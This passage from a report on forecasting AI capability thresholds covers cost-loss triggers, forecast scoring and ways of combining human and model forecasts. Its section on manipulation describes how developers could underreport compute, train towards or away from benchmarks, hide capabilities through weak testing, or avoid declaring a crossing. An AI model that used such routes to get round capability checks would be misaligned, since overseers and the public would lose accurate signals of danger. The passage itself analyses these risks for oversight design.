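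Underreporting would be dishonest but hard to prove from outside. Suppose a developer rents chips that could perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed. If they run at 40% of that speed, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. The developer instead reports 8 × 10²⁴, which implies that they ran at 27%. A regulator would need the training records to check this. A cloud provider that knows only how long the chips were in use cannot easily tell which figure is true. Estimates from benchmark scores can't settle it either, because Epoch AI's are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is more than the factor of 1.5 by which the developer understated the total.

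### Training towards a test or away from it

Developers usually want high scores on public benchmarks because high scores attract customers. But if a high score triggers costly safeguards, they have a reason to want a low one. They could lower the score by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which may make the model safer, or by testing the model with poor tools and too few attempts, which only hides what it can do.

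Critics of METR's time-horizon chart have mostly worried that scores could be too high. In 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics were public, and many of the tasks were hacking exercises or machine learning jobs of the kind that developers were already training their models to do. A company could therefore raise its models' horizons, intentionally or not, by buying training data on similar tasks.

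The critics are right that a few tasks can matter a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours but none of those that took two to four, and METR put its horizon at 59 minutes. The longer range had only about six tasks, most of them hacking contests. Some people suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model in this potentially dangerous skill, which would have shortened its horizon.

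But faking a large advance would take more than one or two extra successes. The fourteen tasks span two doublings of the horizon, or about seven tasks per doubling, so each additional task solved would lengthen the horizon by roughly 10%. Defenders of the chart also point out that the exponential trend covers six years and appears in other sets of tasks. Training towards the test would have to increase steadily to produce that trend by itself.

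A check by METR gives a rough limit on the effect for one model. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 40% shorter when METR used only private tasks. Those tasks may simply be harder, but even if training on public tasks explains the whole difference, it amounts to about three-quarters of a doubling in the horizon. At the rate METR estimated in November 2026, that would make a threshold crossing come less than three months earlier. It could still determine whether a model crosses a fixed cutoff, since a measured horizon of 40 hours would fall to 24.

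### The incentive not to declare a crossing

A company that judges its own models can influence the signal without trading or changing a test. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, crossing a higher threshold could have required very expensive protections or a pause in development, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one.

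Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. The pressure was strong partly because the higher thresholds seemed to require security against state-backed attackers, which the company did not expect to achieve in time without slowing down drastically.

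Ambiguous evidence makes it easier to give in to such pressure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* acknowledges that its capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than the company had expected. METR's range for the acceleration included values above and below the threshold, so staff could have argued for either conclusion without misstating any results.

The new policy reduces the incentive to avoid a declaration by giving it milder consequences. Less than nine months later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. That fits the company's argument, but its models had also improved a great deal, so the policy change may have made no difference. Williams and Freund think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also warn that a report admitting to unacceptable risk will attract less attention than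 a pause would have. Milder consequences may produce more honest declarations, but each one does less to reduce the danger.

Companies do not always act on the incentive. Despite the weeks of delay, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached its Critical level, though a year's delay might have made this harder.

Outside experts may also slant their answers if they know a rule depends on them. They can overstate the danger if they favour regulation, or understate it if they have ties to the industry. Reporting the median limits the effect of one distorted answer, but a coordinated group or an organiser who chooses the panel can still move it.

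### Who can move each signal

The signals differ in who can influence them and how likely anyone is to find out.

| Signal | Who can move it | Cost of moving it | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer | Very low near the threshold, higher far above it | A regulator with the training records; a cloud provider, roughly |
| Test scores and trends | The developer, or the analyst who chooses tasks and dates | Training data for the developer; almost nothing for the analyst | Testers with private tasks; anyone who can rerun the analysis |
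| Market price | Anyone with money, including rivals | Low in a thin market, high in a busy one | The exchange, which can see accounts |
| Expert panel | Its members and organiser | A worse score, if the question resolves | The organiser, and outsiders if it publishes individual answers |
| Company judgement | Executives and staff | Little at first, then lost trust if it comes out | Staff and reviewers with access to the evidence |

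A market is the easiest signal for an outsider to manipulate. With other signals, the main concern is the developer, which usually controls both the evidence and access to it. An explicit model helps only if outsiders can obtain its inputs. Anyone can recompute a trend from published test scores, but a formula that uses a company's confidential data is about as hard to check as the judgement of the company's executives.

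Anthropic has made it somewhat easier for its staff to object. Its updated policy on reporting violations, published in March 2026, added reporting channels and an informal way to ask whether something might be a violation. Employees with regular clearance also receive the unredacted risk reports. But the February rewrite required outside review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund describe this as the company "grading its own homework".

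## From a forecast to a trigger: costs, lead time and combining signals

A forecast becomes a trigger once someone chooses the probability at which to act. That cutoff depends on the harm from acting too early and from acting too late, so a 20% chance can justify action for one developer but not for another. Those harms also help determine which forecaster is more useful and whether a single signal should be enough to trigger action.

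### The cost-loss rule

Suppose safeguards take nine months to build, and a developer decides each month whether to start. Starting now instead of next month changes one thing, which is whether the safeguards will be running during the tenth month from now. Running them that month costs C, whether or not the company turns out to need them. If one of its models has crossed the threshold by then, going without safeguards costs a larger amount, L, because the company must either hold the model back or expose the public to it. With a probability p of crossing within nine months, the expected costs are:

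start now: C

wait a month: p × L

The developer should therefore start when p is greater than C/L. If C is $2 million and L is $10 million, the cutoff is 20%. If the safeguards would prevent only part of the harm, L should include only that part.

Meteorologists have long used this rule to decide when to prepare for bad weather. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting, cites versions from 1952 and 1977. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows that someone with a cost ratio of 0.1 can act on the 90% quantile of a rainfall forecast instead of on a probability. The rule also works with forecasts of when a capability threshold will be crossed, where the equivalent is the date by which there is a 10% chance of a crossing. A developer with that ratio should start when this date is less than nine months away, even if the median forecast is years away.

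A company and a government can agree on the forecast but disagree about L. If a month without safeguards would cost the company $5 million in lost sales and fines, its cutoff is 40%. If the same month would cause society $40 million in expected harm, the government's cutoff is 5%. When the forecast is between 5% and 40%, the government would want the company to start safeguards, and the company would prefer to wait.

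The rule triggers safeguards too early when they are expensive to build and the money is lost if the alarm is false. Waiting a month may then bring test results showing that the safeguards aren't needed, which would save the whole cost, so the cutoff should be somewhat higher than C/L.

### Why the best average score may not give the best trigger

The Brier score gives every possible cost ratio equal weight, as *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) explains. A developer has only one ratio for each decision. Suppose it faces 100 decisions, 50 where the true chance of a crossing is 20% and 50 where it is 80%.

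| | Says when the chance is 20% | Says when the chance is 80% | Expected Brier score | Cost at a ratio of 0.1 | Cost at a ratio of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 5% | 80% | 0.171 | 15 L | 45 L |
| Forecaster B | 20% | 55% | 0.191 | 10 L | 50 L |

A has the better Brier score, but a developer with a ratio of 0.1 does better following B. If it follows A, it never acts on the first kind of decision and misses ten crossings, which makes its total expense 50% higher than if it follows B. B's forecast of 55% instead of 80% adds nothing to this developer's expense because both figures are far above the cutoff. A developer with a ratio of 0.7 does better following A.

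A Murphy diagram shows this by plotting each forecaster's average loss at every cost ratio. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) traces such plots to weather forecasting in the 1950s. *A User-Focused Approach* found that the loss from a set of official forecasts spiked for users who act when the forecast probability reaches 28%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) compared two solar flare forecasts and found that the better one depended on how much weight each cost ratio received.

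For a developer with a low ratio, the important part of the forecast is its fast tail, the chance that a crossing comes much sooner than expected. Two forecasters may both give a median of 20 months but put the chance of a crossing within nine months at 2% and 15%. With a ratio of 0.1, only the 15% forecast justifies action.

The method that is most accurate on average may not be the most accurate in the tails. In the German and Polish COVID-19 study, the crowd did best on cases, but its ranges were too narrow and hardly widened for later weeks. Two weeks ahead, the renewal model's error was 40% higher than the ensemble's, yet Bosse and colleagues found that its ranges were better calibrated than the crowd's because they widened quickly with time. They suggest widening human ranges after collecting them, or showing people a model's forecast to help them judge the uncertainty.

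Forecasts of when something will happen are also hard to compare before it happens. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) shows that the ranking of imperfect forecasters can change with the date scoring stops. A developer scoring forecasts of when a threshold will first be crossed should therefore choose the cutoff date in advance.

### When combining people and models helped

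The largest direct test was the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that sponsored the earlier geopolitical tournaments. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes the research team's entry, SAGE. Over eight months in 2019, 547 people used SAGE to forecast 398 questions on subjects such as elections, disease and oil prices. The organisers randomly assigned them to see historical data alone, historical data with a statistical model's forecasts, or a version of the model they could adjust. Another 538 people forecast the same questions on a separate platform without these aids.

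SAGE's best method had a Brier score of 0.307 (on a scale from 0 to 2), about 10% lower than the best human-only method's 0.340. Most of that advantage came from pooling forecasts better and from drawing on about twice as many people, since the method also used the control group's forecasts. When Benjamin and colleagues rebuilt the method step by step, better pooling of the control group's forecasts gave 31% of the advantage. Adding SAGE's own forecasters brought the total to 97%, and adding model forecasts to the final average supplied the remaining 3%.

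Showing people the models' forecasts may have helped more than adding those forecasts to the average. On questions for which SAGE's strongest model was available, groups that could see model forecasts had combined scores 6% better than groups that could not. Adding the models to the average improved scores by a further 2 to 3%. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own. Seeing a model's forecast helped skilled forecasters but not average ones, and few people used the option to adjust the model.

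The models were most useful when few people had answered a question. Benjamin and colleagues deleted forecasters at random and found that accuracy fell less if the average forecast included a model. This matters for AI thresholds because a company may have only a handful of qualified forecasters. The models and the crowd also tended to do badly on different questions, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.3.

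A weak forecast can still improve an ensemble if its errors differ from those of the other forecasts. One of Bosse and colleagues' models was consistently worse than the ensemble at forecasting deaths, yet adding it would have improved the ensemble at every horizon. Adding both their crowd forecast and their renewal model cut the ensemble's error on cases by 10% two weeks ahead, but raised its error on deaths by 1% two weeks ahead and 5% four weeks ahead. McAndrew and colleagues merged human and model forecasts for the United States, which also helped mainly with cases. About 70% of the human forecasts they needed were missing at the models' deadline, compared with about a third of the model forecasts, and the gain on cases depended partly on how they filled the gaps.

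Outside forecasting, combinations of people and AI usually beat people alone, but not the better of people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The combinations outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, they fell about a third of a standard deviation short of whichever did better alone. The same team's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) found the same pattern for mostly older kinds of AI. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the division of labour may not be the cause.

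The track records for AI are too short to show which signal is better, so the main reason to combine signals is to protect against choosing the wrong one. If a developer knew which was better, it would often do best to use that one alone.

### When people override a model

A developer could also let a model set the trigger and allow staff to overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in a large American city who received an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release each defendant. The judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with using the algorithm alone to release the same share of defendants.

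Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat it, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or finances. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events, detaining more low-risk people after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

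Business forecasters have a better record. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts that planners at four companies could adjust by hand. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies, but upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic. The review *Forecasting* (2020) concludes that adjustments can help when they add important information, and that a rare large error can make people distrust a good model.

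AI developers' staff have such information because they know about planned training runs and new methods before any trend reflects them. But they also have a reason to be optimistic about how much time is left. Bail judges decide enough cases for researchers to identify which judges are good, but a company may see only a few threshold crossings. It could instead score its staff's forecasts of more frequent outcomes, such as the next model's test results, and give more weight to overrides by those who forecast well.

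### A worked case

Suppose a developer needs stronger safeguards once its models reach a time horizon of 160 hours, and its best model is now at 20. The safeguards take nine months. The horizon has to double three times (20 to 40 to 80 to 160), so the time left depends on which of METR's doubling times continues:

| Doubling time | Time to 160 hours | Slack after nine months of work |
|---|---|---|
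| 7 months | 21 months | 12 months |
| 3.6 months | 10.8 months | 1.8 months |

The developer could wait a year at the slower rate but only 1.8 months at the faster one. That is half a doubling, so the developer would have no time left if the model's true horizon were 28 hours instead of 20. METR's uncertainty about individual horizons has been much larger than that difference.

The developer needs a probability to apply the cost-loss rule. Suppose its model gives a median waiting time of 10.8 months before the crossing, with a 68% range of about 5 to 22 months. If the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, the chance of a crossing within nine months is 40%. Also suppose that a panel of forecasters, some of whom expect progress to slow, puts that chance at 25%.

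One way to combine the two is to average their log-odds. A probability of 40% has odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and 25% has odds of 0.33. Averaging the logarithms is the same as taking the square root of the product:

√(0.67 × 0.33) = 0.47, and 0.47/1.47 = 32%

The table shows what each forecast implies at different cost ratios.

| Cost ratio (C/L) | Model (40%) | Panel (25%) | Combined (32%) |
|---|---|---|---|
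| 0.10 | Start | Start | Start |
| 0.20 | Start | Start | Start |
| 0.30 | Start | Wait | Start |
| 0.35 | Start | Wait | Wait |
| 0.50 | Wait | Wait | Wait |

The disagreement matters only if C/L is between 0.25 and 0.40. With C at $2 million a month and L at $10 million, the ratio is 0.20, so the developer should start now whichever forecast it believes. It would learn more from checking its estimate of L than from asking the panel and the modellers to agree.

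Within that middle range, the method of combining matters too. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that averaging log-odds is right when both sources are reporting the same evidence, but too timid when each has independent evidence. Suppose the model and the panel both started from a 10% chance, and separate evidence raised one to 40% and the other to 25%. Each piece of evidence then counts in full, and the combined odds are:

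0.67 × 0.33 × (0.9/0.1) = 2, or a probability of 67%

That is high enough to act at every ratio in the table. In practice, the panel and the model would probably both rely on METR's chart, so the answer should be closer to 32%. But if the panel based its 25% on something else, such as knowledge of a new training method, 32% is too low. The developer should therefore ask panelists for their reasons as well as their numbers. Tammet and colleagues found that no fixed weighting of the log-odds is exactly right when the evidence partly overlaps.

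The cost ratio also determines when a developer should start. If nothing changes, the model's forecast for the following nine months rises from 40% now to about 46% in a month and just over 50% in two months. A developer with a ratio of 0.5 would therefore start in two months. A developer with a ratio of 0.1 should have started nearly five months ago, assuming the model's forecast dates were the same then.

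A developer can also divide the work into steps that start at different probabilities, depending on how much effort each step takes compared with the delay it prevents. Drafting a security plan takes relatively little effort, so it may be worth starting at a 5% chance, while moving hundreds of engineers off other projects may have to wait until the chance reaches 30%.

### Three ways to use two signals

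A developer that doesn't want to merge its forecasts into one number can act when either signal triggers, act only when both do, or use a model that is cheap to run to trigger closer testing and have people judge the results. Suppose there are 100 separate decisions, and in 20 of them a threshold will be crossed within the lead time. Each signal detects 80% of these crossings and gives a false alarm in 20% of the other cases, and the signals' errors are independent.

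For the testing design, the developer sets the model's cutoff lower, so that it detects 95% of crossings but gives false alarms 40% of the time. The people who review the test results then confirm 90% of the real crossings and reject 80% of the false alarms. Each round of testing costs 1% of L. With these invented figures, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Missed crossings | False alarms | Cost at a ratio of 0.05 | Cost at 0.25 | Cost at 0.60 |
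|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal triggers | 0.8 | 28.8 | 3.2 L | 12.8 L | 29.6 L |
| Both must agree | 7.2 | 3.2 | 8.0 L | 11.2 L | 16.8 L |
| Model triggers testing, people judge | 2.9 | 6.4 | 4.6 L | 9.3 L | 17.5 L |

Letting either signal trigger the safeguard works best when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Requiring both signals to agree misses more than a third of the crossings, so it makes sense only for safeguards whose drawbacks are nearly as bad as the harm they prevent. Testing works best for cases between these two.

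The first two designs differ less if the signals make the same mistakes. If the model and the panel always erred together, both designs would miss four crossings and give 16 false alarms, the same as one signal alone. A rival could delay a developer by manipulating just one signal upward if either can trigger the safeguards, and a developer could avoid the safeguards by keeping just one signal low if both must agree.

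*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise in which a person and a machine decide separately and a second person breaks any tie. If people are right 80% of the time, the machine is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final decision is right 91% of the time. Across six sets of past decisions, including two on geopolitical forecasting, this method was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgements. But the machine alone was even more accurate in all six, partly because people and machines often made the same mistakes.

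Berger and colleagues also show that changing the machine's cutoff makes the method more or less cautious, ranging from accepting a single person's "yes" to requiring a "yes" from both people. A developer could likewise require its model and panel to agree but lower the cutoff for each to reduce misses.

In the worked case, with a ratio of 0.3, the model's 40% would start the safeguards if either signal could trigger them, but the panel's 25% would block them if both had to agree. Under the testing design, the model's forecast would prompt closer testing, much as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds do. The tests would have to show how fast AI models are improving as well as what they can do now, because an AI model at 20 hours will fail a test that requires 160.

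If the tests and review take two months, safeguards started afterwards will be ready in eleven months instead of nine, which is too late if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. The developer should therefore base the alert on the chance of a crossing within eleven months, which is 51% under its model. It could also begin the cheapest safeguards during the tests. Austin's thresholds similarly allowed for the patients who would still arrive after the city tightened its restrictions.
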